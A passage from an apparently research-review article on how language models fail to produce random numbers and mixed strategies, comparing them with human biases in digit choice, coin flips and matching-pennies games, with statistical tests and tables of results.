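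They also checked whether each draw depended on earlier ones, using the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each draw and the draw a given number of steps before it. For independent draws, it is zero at every distance, apart from noise. Including the full history in the prompt had corrected the digit frequencies, but it also made the draws depend on each other. The autocorrelation was slightly negative for up to about ten steps, so a high digit tended to lead to lower ones. With only the last draw in the prompt, the autocorrelation was strong and changed sign at every step, as it would if high and low digits alternated.

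### Lists with too few repeats

A list can have the right frequencies and still be far from random. West and Potts asked the Llama-3.1 base model and its four aligned versions for lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10, and counted the repeats in each list (10 minus the number of different integers).

We can work out how many repeats a perfect sampler would produce. It misses a particular integer on one draw with probability 10/11, and on all ten with probability $(10/11)^{10}$, or about 0.386. Each of the 11 integers therefore appears in the list with probability 0.614, so a list contains about 6.8 different integers on average. The expected number of repeats is

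$$10 - 11\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 3.2.$$

A list with no repeats is very rare. Its probability is $11!/11^{10}$, or about 1 in 650.

In West and Potts's truly random lists, the most common number of repeats was three. It was also three in the base model's lists, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but zero for every aligned version. Of the aligned versions, the SFT ones were closest to a perfect sampler. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to be random, as the next section discusses.

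Avoiding repeats makes the frequencies look good almost automatically. A list of ten different integers from 0 to 10 leaves out only one. Even if a model left out the same integer every time, each of the other ten would have a pooled frequency of 10%, compared with the correct 9.1%, and the TV distance from uniform would be only 1/11, or 0.09. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four aligned versions had chi-square values between 18 and 23 for their lists, lower than the base model's 29, so judged by frequencies alone they were better samplers. At 8 billion parameters, the base model's frequencies were still much closer to uniform, with a chi-square value of 14 compared with 52 to 129 for the aligned versions.

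The order of the integers was also predictable. In lists from Llama-Instruct and from the DPO and full versions of Tulu, an integer's probability depended strongly on its position in the list, while the base and SFT versions showed little of this dependence. GPT-4o's lists of 20 draws also had nearly the same order each time. Taking the first number from each of 100 such lists therefore gives a biased sample, even if the lists are perfectly balanced. Shuffling a list with ordinary code removes the pattern in the order but can't restore the missing repeats, so the list still resembles a sample drawn without replacement.

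### Testing a list for independence

A few lines of code can check a list for these faults. Suppose a model has written 1,000 digits from 0 to 9, which should all be equally likely. Four counts give most of the information. The first is how often each digit appears. The second is the number of *runs*, or unbroken stretches of the same digit, so 7, 7, 2 contains two runs. The third is the number of repeated digits within each of 100 blocks of ten. The fourth is a ten-by-ten table of how often each digit follows every digit, including itself. A chi-square test compares the table with what the overall frequencies predict.

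| Count | Perfect sampler | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square of the digit frequencies | About 9 on average; above 21.7 or below 2.1 in 1% of lists each | A high value means that the model has favourite digits. A very low one means that it is balancing the counts. |
| Average repeats per block of ten | 3.5, usually between 3.3 and 3.7 | A low value means that the model avoids digits it has used recently. |
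| Number of runs | About 900, usually between 882 and 919 | Too many runs mean that it avoids giving the same digit twice in a row. Too few mean that it gets stuck on a digit. |
| Chi-square of the table of successive digits | About 81 on average; above 114 in 1% of lists | A high value means that the last digit helps predict the next one. |

The digits 0 to 9 written in order 100 times would have exactly equal frequencies and a chi-square of 0, which is itself suspicious. The list would have 1,000 runs and no repeats in any block, and each digit would completely determine the next.

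Biased frequencies also change the counts of repeats and runs. A model that answers 7 in all 1,000 separate calls produces a single run, even though the calls are independent. To separate bias from dependence, one can shuffle the draws many times in code and recount the repeats and runs after each shuffle. Shuffling keeps the frequencies but removes any meaningful order. If the original count falls well outside the range of the shuffled counts, the draws depend on each other. Draws from separate calls should pass this check however biased they are, so a failure would suggest that the conversations were not fresh or that the model changed partway through.

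None of the four counts can detect a model that writes nearly the same list every time, because a memorised list can look random on its own. Detecting this requires several lists, so that the digits at each position can be compared. Two independent lists of 1,000 random digits should agree at about 100 positions.

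## How people produce randomness, and how models compare

Like language models, people who try to choose at random pick 7 too often and repeat themselves too rarely. Some researchers therefore treat the models' failures as human ones. Coronado-Blázquez writes that language models "are nothing but reproducing our own human cognitive biases". Psychologists measured these biases long before language models existed, so we can compare people and models one bias at a time.

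### Why people choose 7

In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind, and pooled the answers with those of three earlier studies. Ansari reports that 28.4% of the 1,770 respondents chose 7, compared with the 10% expected if every digit were equally likely.

Kubovy and Psotka tested whether people choose 7 simply because they like it, perhaps because it is lucky or because a week has seven days. According to a newsletter essay by Ian Leslie, the share choosing 7 fell to 17% when the range was 6 to 15, and to about the same level when the range stayed at 0 to 9 but the experimenter casually added "like 7". If people simply liked 7, the share should not have fallen in either case. When people chose from the twenties, 27.7% of 166 said 27, but when they chose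 from the seventies, only 15.5% of 139 said 77.

Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people choose a number that will look spontaneous, and that 77 looks too obvious. They conjectured that 7 looks spontaneous because it is the only digit left after ruling out 0 and 1 as endpoints, 5 as the midpoint, the even numbers, and the multiples of 3. These rules can't be the whole explanation, because they would exclude 27, a multiple of 3, and favour 23 instead. People may have applied the rules only to the last digit.

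Testing models on the range 6 to 15 would be informative, but Ansari and Coronado-Blázquez used only ranges that start at 1. The closest result is from Jang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o mostly switched to 3 when they ruled out 7.

In larger ranges, people and models agree less. When Discover's *The Power of...7 ?* collected informal results from readers for the range 1 to 20, 17 and 7 were equally popular, whereas the most common favourite among Ansari's aligned models was 14. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number from 1 to 100 and another group for their favourite. Among the random picks, 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place. Nelson lists 42 among the notable favourites, along with 7, 13 and 69. So a model that answers 42 when asked for a random number is closer to people naming a favourite than to people picking at random.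 The two groups together had only 567 people, which is too few to rank 100 numbers reliably but enough to reveal a preference anywhere near as strong as GPT-4o's for 42.

### Too many switches and too few repeats

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce a random series from between 2 and 26 symbols. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness. The most common was *negative recency*, in which people switch symbols too often and repeat them too rarely. Only Ross (1955) claimed that people were good at the task. His subjects stamped cards with an X or an O, and Wagenaar suggests that using the same stamp again was easier than switching, which could have cancelled the usual bias toward switching.

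People also tend to follow the natural order of the symbols, so that 4 leads to 5 or 3 too often. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found in *Not all numbers are equal* that adults favour small numbers when they produce random sequences from 1 to 10, while children, most of them aged 8 to 11, favour larger ones. Mingolo, Prpic and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the small number bias*, trace the adult habit to two causes. Small numbers are more common in everyday use, and people attend slightly more to the left side of space, where they tend to imagine small numbers. The bias appeared when the two causes acted in the same direction and disappeared when they conflicted.

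*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) summarises later measurements of how people make up coin flips. People start more than 80% of their sequences with heads, and they switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

A 60% switching rate makes the next flip only slightly predictable. Suppose someone switches with probability $a$, and we predict the opposite of the last flip with that probability. The average squared error of the prediction is

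$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

This error is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.24 for a sequence that switches 60% of the time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg report that the best prediction of real human flips, which uses the previous seven flips, has an error slightly above 0.24.

### Theories of the human bias

Wagenaar found no decisive evidence for any one theory. Some psychologists blamed short-term memory, since a person who can't keep count of past symbols can't balance them properly. Others thought that people try to equalise the frequencies within short stretches. People may also have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. An experimenter can test this without asking people to produce anything, by showing them finished sequences and asking which are random. In three such experiments, including one of Wagenaar's own, people generally could not pick out the random sequences and preferred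 ones with too many switches. Two other experiments reported that people could, but one gave no data and the other used sequences with obvious patterns.

Hahn and Warren later proposed, in 2009, that people's mistaken idea of randomness comes from limited memory. In 20 flips of a fair coin, the sequence HHHT appears at least once 75% of the time, but HHHH appears only 48% of the time. The two are equally likely at any given position, but occurrences of HHHH can overlap, so they cluster together and more stretches of 20 flips contain none. Someone who experiences coin flips in short stretches would therefore be right to find long runs rare, and might then avoid them when making up a sequence.

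Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, turned this theory into a simple formula. If $p$ is the requested probability of tails and $\bar{x}$ is the share of tails in the last $w$ flips, the next flip is tails with probability

$$P(\text{tails}) = \max(0, \min(1,\ 2p - \bar{x})).$$

For a fair coin and a window of five flips, the chance of another tail falls to 20% when the window holds four tails and to zero when it holds five, so a run never goes past five. An actual fair coin produces a run of six or more in about 54% of sequences of 50 flips.

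### The same tasks given to models

Bigelow and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to simulate a weighted coin, and collected 200 sequences of up to 50 flips for each of 13 probabilities of tails. In the sequences from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, the average share of tails roughly matched the requested probability. But the share varied too little from one sequence to the next, and long runs were too rare. The formula with a window of five matched these sequences better than independent flips did, though the model repeated some stretches of 20 flips more often than the formula predicts. When the requested probability was exactly 50%, the model mostly alternated heads and tails, so the main comparison used 51%.

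Limited memory is an unlikely cause of the models' bias, since a model has its whole list in its context, much like a person who writes symbols down and can look back at them. Wagenaar warned that being able to look back matters for people, because someone who calls out symbols has to remember them.

In one comparison, people and GPT-3.5 erred in opposite directions when producing random digits. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of the digits 0 to 9 from GPT-3.5 and compared them with published data from 37 people. The people dictated digits for as long as they liked, but Harrison gave the model a target length because it otherwise stopped too soon.

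| Share of successive pairs | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Next digit up | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| Next digit down | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

GPT-3.5's sequences averaged 308 digits. A random sequence of that length contains about 31 immediate repeats. At the human rate it would contain 23, and at GPT-3.5's rate fewer than one. Harrison counts the model's avoidance of patterns as an advantage over people. That is fair for neighbouring digits, where GPT-3.5 was closer to chance, but it almost never repeated a digit immediately, which was a much larger error than the human one.

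Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared six models with published human data on coin flips. When asked for 20 fair flips at a temperature of 1, the models started with heads in 81% to 100% of sequences. Even at higher temperatures, most models switched about five times in eight flips, compared with 3.5 times for a fair coin and 4.2 at the human rate. If switching were the only pattern, the formula above would give a prediction error of about 0.20, which would make these models easier to predict than people. But the error varied widely between models. It was 0.149 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.248 for Llama 3.1 at the same size, which is closer to a fair coin than people get.

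The models' biases also depend on details that have little to do with randomness. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65% of the time when it wrote its flips with spaces between them, but only 38% when it wrote them as one unbroken string. Word order in the request affects people too. They start with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% when they mention tails first. GPT-3.5 shifted in the same direction, but Qwen did the opposite, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads was mentioned first and 91% when tails was.

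The models in these three comparisons are old, mostly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama 3 family, and none of the experimenters ran their own tests on people. Gu and colleagues found that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still balances its draws when its previous draws are in its context, though they didn't compare it with people.

### Which human biases models share

| Bias | People | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
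| Choosing 7 from ten numbers | 28.4% | The favourite in 28 of 33 set-ups, often with a share above 90% |
| Preferring odd numbers | Part of Kubovy and Psotka's conjecture | Clear only for the range 1 to 100 |
| Avoiding endpoints | Part of the conjecture | Almost total in small models |
| Avoiding the midpoint | Part of the conjecture | Essentially absent |
| Avoiding round numbers | Not part of the conjecture | Strong, especially for multiples of 10 |
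| Preferring small numbers in sequences | Found in adults | Not visible in GPT-3.5, whose digits averaged 4.49 where chance gives 4.5 |
| Avoiding repeats | Moderate | Nearly total in GPT-3.5's digits |
| Counting up or down | More than chance | Less than chance in GPT-3.5 |
| Starting coin flips with heads | About 80% | 81% to 100% |

The midpoint is a clear disagreement, because the most common favourite in the range 1 to 5 is 3. The entry for round numbers is less certain, because people could have a bias that one theory of single digits doesn't include. Nelson notes that people seek out round numbers when they state preferences, but stating a preference is different from picking a number at random.

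### One person or a crowd

Even when people and models favour the same number, people's answers vary far more. Seven was the most common digit in Kubovy and Psotka's data, at 28.4%, so the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same digit is between 14% and 26%. GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls for the range 1 to 10, so two calls agree 94% of the time. Measured by entropy, the respondents' answers are as varied as an even choice among roughly four to nine digits, while GPT-4o's are equivalent to a choice among 1.2 at most.

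Because each person answered only once, the 28.4% figure does not show how any one person chooses. It could mean that 28.4% of people would say 7 every time and the others never would, or that each person says 7 on 28.4% of occasions. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to ask the same person many times without letting them remember their earlier answers.

Making separate calls to a model is like repeatedly asking one person who has a strong habit and no memory of earlier answers. 200 calls to GPT-4o are therefore a poor substitute for asking 200 people, even though its favourite number is one that people often pick too. Combining different models adds some variety, but not much for the range 1 to 10, where most of them favour 7. Their favourites differ more for 1 to 100, though 42 is still the most common. Nelson's respondents had no comparable favourite.

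Sequences are easier to compare, because each person produces a whole series, so any bias in it must be that person's own. Wagenaar notes that people sometimes differed considerably. A single model's sequences can be far more alike. Llama 3 began 97.4% of its sequences with HTHH, an opening that a fair coin produces about 6% of the time.

### Whether models inherit the bias from human text

Leslie attributes the models' preference for 7 to human text, where the number only has to be somewhat over-represented for a model to settle on it. But pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, so the model should not exaggerate them. Human text could therefore explain why 7 is the favourite, but not why an aligned model gives it almost every time. This fits West and Potts's results for Llama-3.1, whose base version already had a slight preference for 7.

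The avoidance of repeats and round numbers is harder to attribute to human text. Base and aligned models are pretrained on the same text, but only the aligned models did this in West and Potts's lists and Ansari's number picks.

To find the source of the switching bias, Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents from Wikipedia and 500,000 from C4, a large collection of web text. They found no sequences of ten or more coin flips in either, and only 13 genuine examples on a statistics forum. The sequences of H and T in training text come mostly from computer code, where an H tends to follow another H. When the researchers asked models to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or a control group, Llama 3.1 switched groups 80% of the time, while sequences of this kind in clinical text switch only about 33% of the time.

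This is good evidence that models don't copy human coin flips, but they could still learn a more general notion of what looks random, for instance from descriptions of randomness. The human bias could also enter during alignment training, if the people who write or rate responses prefer lists with few repeats. That is plausible given the experiments in which people failed to recognise random sequences. One could test it by training one copy of a base model on people's ratings of random lists and another on ratings from a statistical test, then comparing how often each copy repeats itself.

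## Rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and matching pennies

Unlike in the tasks covered so far, a biased draw in a competitive game can lose the model points, because an opponent who can predict its moves can choose moves that beat them. Games are also a harder test than tasks that state the odds, because the model has to work out for itself that it should randomise, and with what probabilities.

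### The cost of being predictable

In game theory, a *pure strategy* fixes one move, and a *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each move. Take rock-paper-scissors, where the winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and the opponent knows these probabilities but not the next move. The opponent's average score per round is then

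$$\text{paper: } r - s, \qquad \text{rock: } s - p, \qquad \text{scissors: } p - r.$$

If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth, gaining an average of 0.3 points a round. An opponent who always plays rock loses an average of 0.1 points a round, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.2. If the player always chooses rock, an opponent who plays paper gains 1 point every round.

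The three scores always add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent has a reply that wins on average. They are all zero only when $r = p = s$. Playing each move a third of the time is therefore the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. It is a *mixed-strategy equilibrium* because the players choose their moves at random. A player's *exploitability* is how much more the opponent earns on average with the best reply than at equilibrium.

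To be safe, a player needs to be unpredictable as well as use the right frequencies. Someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each move a third of the time, but loses every round once an opponent notices the cycle. At equilibrium, a player has no immediate reason to mix moves, because always playing rock also averages zero against an opponent who chooses each move a third of the time. Mixing matters only because an opponent could otherwise learn the player's pattern.

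### An opponent that reads the probabilities

West and Potts had the Llama-3.1 base model and its four aligned versions play 500 games of ten rounds each, with the earlier rounds in the prompt. The temperature was 1, with no top-p or top-k cutoff. The opponent was a program that read the model's next-token probabilities before each round, added them up for each move, and played whatever beat the most likely move.

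They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and the program searches the most likely one. The model's best strategy is to choose uniformly. With $n$ places, a uniform hider wins $(n-1)/n$ of the rounds and loses $1/n$, for a net score of $1 - 2/n$. West and Potts give this as 71.4 points per 100 rounds, which corresponds to seven places. The table shows each version's wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

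| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games at both sizes. Its lead over the SFT version was small in rock-paper-scissors, but in hide-and-seek it was more than 40 points ahead of every aligned version. Larger models generally did better, except for Llama-Instruct, which did worse at 70 billion parameters in both games. When asked for a random number, however, the 70-billion-parameter versions had been further from uniform than the smaller ones.

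Because the program always assumes the model will make its most likely move, a model's loss rate is roughly the average probability of that move. In hide-and-seek, the program found the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct in 69.0% of rounds and the base model in 24.5%, compared with 14.3% for a hider choosing uniformly at random. In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-Instruct lost 67.1% of rounds and the base model 49.4%, while uniform play would lose 33.3%. So the base model was also far from equilibrium in this game, with about half its probability on a single move.

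In rock-paper-scissors, every aligned version was also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, giving its most likely move a higher probability. The base models did not consistently do this. West and Potts compare the aligned models' behavior to the way people grow more confident after a good result.

This opponent is much stronger than any ordinary one. By the last round of a game, a human opponent has seen only nine moves, too few to estimate three probabilities well, let alone how they shift after a win. The scores are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how the models would do against people. But the worst case is possible in practice, because anyone can read an open model's probabilities by running it on the same prompt, or estimate a closed model's probabilities from many separate calls. A uniform player would be safe even then, because the opponent can't see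 the random number the decoder will use.

### Stating the equilibrium without playing it

A model might play badly because it cannot identify the equilibrium. Silva (2024) tested this possibility in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, using Mistral v0.3 on rock-paper-scissors and *matching pennies*. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each should play heads half the time.

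The model correctly stated the equilibrium of both games. Silva then asked it to play each game 1,000 times, with and without an instruction to follow the mixed-strategy equilibrium. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier calculation to the model's moves.

| Game | Instruction | The model's moves | Best reply's net score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | None | heads 77.9% | 0.56 |
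| Matching pennies | Play the equilibrium | heads 81.6% | 0.63 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | None | rock 51.6%, paper 0%, scissors 48.4% | 0.48 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Play the equilibrium | rock 6.7%, paper 18.7%, scissors 74.6% | 0.56 |

The instruction made the model slightly easier to beat in both games. Each request had only one wording, so these small differences could be due to chance, but the instruction clearly didn't help.

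When Silva asked the model to choose its moves in Python, it wrote programs that picked each move with equal probability, which is correct for standard matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. But it wrote essentially the same programs after Silva changed the payoffs, so it sampled accurately from the strategy for the original game. In the modified matching pennies, the opponent won 7 points instead of 1 when both players chose heads, so the model should have played heads only a fifth of the time. If it plays heads half the time, an opponent who always plays heads averages 3 points a round, compared with 0.6 at equilibrium. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, beating rock with paper was worth 2 points, and the model should have played scissors half the time.

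Some newer models have the opposite problem. Yang and Zhang gave several of them an asymmetric version of matching pennies, and the models derived the correct mix of moves but did not play it.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested how models choose a mix separately from how they carry it out. The game is a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt (2001) had given to people in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize.

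| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

To find the equilibrium, suppose Row plays Top with probability $t$. Column then averages $2 - t$ from Left and $1 + t$ from Right. If one of these were higher, Column would always choose it, and Row could take advantage. At equilibrium the two must therefore be equal, so $t = 1/2$. Similarly, if Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row averages $kq + (1-q)$ from Top and $q + 2(1-q)$ from Bottom. These are equal when

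$$kq + 1 - q = 2 - q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{k}.$$

Each player's probabilities thus depend on the other player's prizes. Row should play Top half the time whatever the value of $k$, even though raising $k$ makes Top look more attractive. Column should play Left less often as $k$ rises, 50% of the time at $k = 2$, 25% at $k = 4$ and 12.5% at $k = 8$.

Foster gave this game to six models in separate calls. The prompts listed the prizes in dollars and used neutral letters for the moves. Twelve versions of each prompt varied the letters and their order. The table shows the models' choices at $k = 8$ when they reasoned before answering.

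| Player | Top, as Row | Left, as Column |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 46.9% |

People playing as Row do much the same. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% chose Top. Goeree and Holt attribute such departures to unequal payoffs combined with people's imprecise guesses about what others will do. A later paper, *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), explained human choices across several games of this type with a model that combined noisy decisions and risk aversion.

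For at least one model, Gemini, the similarity to people is weaker evidence than it looks. With a base prize of $100, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row at $k = 4$ and in 27% at $k = 8$. It evidently recognised the experiment, and its training data may have included how people behaved in it. The other models almost never mentioned either name.

Foster also read 68 randomly selected replies. All 28 from Gemma and Qwen contained the correct equilibrium and then a reason for choosing one action. When the model played Row, the reason was often that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top the better choice. When it played Column and chose Right, the reply often noted that Right had the larger equilibrium probability. GPT-4o similarly tends to give the more likely option when asked for a 70/30 choice. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin at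 equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

Both actions earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so picking one after finding the equilibrium is not an arithmetic mistake. The choice lowers the model's payoff only when the opponent can predict it, as anyone with access to the same model can. At $k = 8$, two copies of the same model with the same prompt chose the same action as Row 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% at equilibrium.

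Some of the reasoning also depended on contradictory beliefs. As Row, Gemini usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to justify Top, but as Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and chose Right. If two copies of Gemini played each other at $k = 8$, Column would win almost every time.

### When a 50% share is not a mix

As with the parity gap, pooling the two listing orders can hide completely predictable choices. At $k = 2$, both players should mix evenly, and all six models chose Top in about half of their replies when playing Row. But Gemma chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Qwen and Nemotron did so in all but a few replies, and the three closed models did so in at least 348 of 360. Nemotron's 46.9% for Left at $k = 8$ has the same cause.

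Gemini's replies as Column at $k = 2$ were an exception. They varied even when the prompt was identical, and two copies agreed only 50% of the time, the rate expected from an even mix.

Foster also tested the three open models without reasoning, and found that reasoning made their choices as Row more predictable. At $k = 8$, Nemotron chose Top in 55.4% of its immediate answers and 96.9% of its answers after reasoning, while Qwen's share rose from 65.3% to 99.4%. Gemma already chose Top in 97.2% of its immediate answers. Raising the temperature of the immediate answers pushed choices toward 50%, whatever the equilibrium was. When the temperature increased from 0.25 to 1.5, Gemma's share of Left at $k = 8$ rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the correct 12.5%.

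### Adding a random-number tool

These models could fail by choosing the wrong probabilities for their moves or by being unable to sample from the right ones. In a separate task that prescribed the probabilities, none of the six models reliably matched them without help, but all six came close with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Foster then offered the tool in the game and left the models to decide whether to use it and how to turn a number into a move.

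To measure exploitability, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to pick the opponent's best action, and scored that action against the other half. The gains are percentages of what the opponent would earn at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Decisions using the tool, $k$ = 4 and 8 | Top at $k$ = 8, with tool | Left at $k$ = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
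|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% [−7.3, 4.3] |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% [−1.9, 9.3] |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% [2.1, 5.8] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% [4.0, 9.2] |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% [8.9, 13.3] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% [10.1, 17.3] |

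With the tool, the opponent's gain against Haiku and Luna is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the opponent still gains between 4% and 14% against the other four models. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's, but its interval is wider and includes zero because Foster collected only 10 replies per prompt from the closed models, compared with 40 from the open ones. Luna's choices also differed significantly from equilibrium in three of the four settings with $k$ above 2. Haiku's did not in any of them, so the evidence that the tool solved the problem is better for Haiku.

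Gemma and Gemini seem to use the tool to break ties. At $k = 2$, where neither action looks better, Gemma used it in 98% of decisions and Gemini in all of them. At $k = 8$, their reasoning usually favored one action, so they had no tie to break with a random number, and use of the tool fell to 38% for Gemini and about 2% for Gemma.

Nemotron used the tool but chose the wrong mix. As Column at $k = 8$, it played Left about 31% of the time, so a Row player who always chose Top would earn 68% more than at equilibrium. This setting accounts for most of Nemotron's 13.7%. Nemotron would also gain against that opponent, averaging about 1.69 times the base prize compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. Both players can gain because the game is not zero-sum at $k = 8$. However, a model that always plays Top as Row loses if Column responds with Right, because Row's average falls from 1.875 times the base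 prize to 1.

Foster's results suggest different remedies for the two failures. When the right mix is known, a user can state it and supply the tool. When the model has to find the mix, the user also needs to check how often it chooses each action, which can reveal a bad mix but not correct it.

### Looking for a cause inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied the play and internal workings of four open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. In matching pennies, two copies of a model played 50 rounds, with the history and the 50/50 equilibrium in the prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, with no reasoning, Llama-3-8B drifted toward one side of the coin. The three larger models chose the two sides almost equally often, but by switching between them at a high rate. At a temperature of 0, which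 rules out mixing, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, so each chose each side exactly half the time, and one copy won all 50 rounds.

The internal cause they found concerns a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium requires no randomness. The three larger models still cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning.

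Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured which action Llama-3-8B favoured at each of its 32 layers. It favoured defecting for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then climbed to 0.95, before the final layer cut it to 0.39. Llama-3-70B had a similar late rise but a much smaller drop at the end. Changing Llama-3-8B's internal activity along one direction at a single layer moved the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.925. The late rise disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

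This mechanism does not explain the failure to mix, since changing activity along the same direction had no reliable effect on matching pennies. Training also plays a different role. The base version of Llama-3-8B showed an even stronger pull toward cooperation than the aligned version, whereas in West and Potts's games the base models came closest to equilibrium.

### What a single unpaid decision leaves open

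Foster's prompt described a one-time decision against someone the model would never meet again. A model might mix more if it expected the opponent to learn from its moves. The repeated games give little reason to expect this, but older models played those games, without a random-number tool. Foster had no live opponent and calculated the gains afterwards from recorded replies, so it is unknown how quickly a real opponent would find the weaknesses.

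The dollar prizes existed only in the text, and the prompt contained no instruction to maximise earnings. In all ten sampled replies in which Haiku played Left as Column, it broke the tie using the two players' joint earnings. That is a mistake only if Haiku was supposed to maximise its own prize alone, as the equilibrium calculation assumes.

Raising the hypothetical base prize from $10 to $1,000 did not consistently move play toward equilibrium, but hypothetical prizes are a poor substitute for real payment. Foster notes that in lottery experiments with people, larger hypothetical prizes leave risk aversion unchanged, while larger real ones increase it. Experience may also matter, since professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who face such choices repeatedly and for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium mix than people in laboratory games.

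## Simulated survey respondents

A model that keeps making the same choice loses games to opponents who can predict it, and in a survey it misrepresents public opinion, because pollsters want to measure the spread of answers. Researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice called *silicon sampling* that Lisa Argyle and colleagues helped popularise in 2023.

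The standard procedure starts with a *persona*, a short description such as "a 45-year-old white man with a college degree who votes Republican". The researcher gives the model the persona, a survey question and the answer options, and records one answer. The researcher then repeats this with other personas, often a hundred or more, and pools the answers as if they came from a poll. If $\pi_i(x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $x$ as persona $i$, the expected pooled result from $n$ personas is

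$$P(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(x).$$

The procedure assumes that each call is a random draw from the answers of people who fit the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) traces this assumption to survey theory, which treats a person's answer as partly random.

If every persona gives its group's more common answer, the pooled result can still be right by luck. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a tax. The personas' pooled support is 50%, which is correct, but the gap between the groups is 100 points instead of 20. If the shares are 60% and 55%, pooled support is 100% instead of 57.5%.

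### A hundred personas and a hundred Pew questions

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-4o with 100 questions from OpinionQA, a benchmark built from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. Each question had five ordered options. The 100 personas were defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations drawn from a Pew survey. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona, at a temperature of 1.

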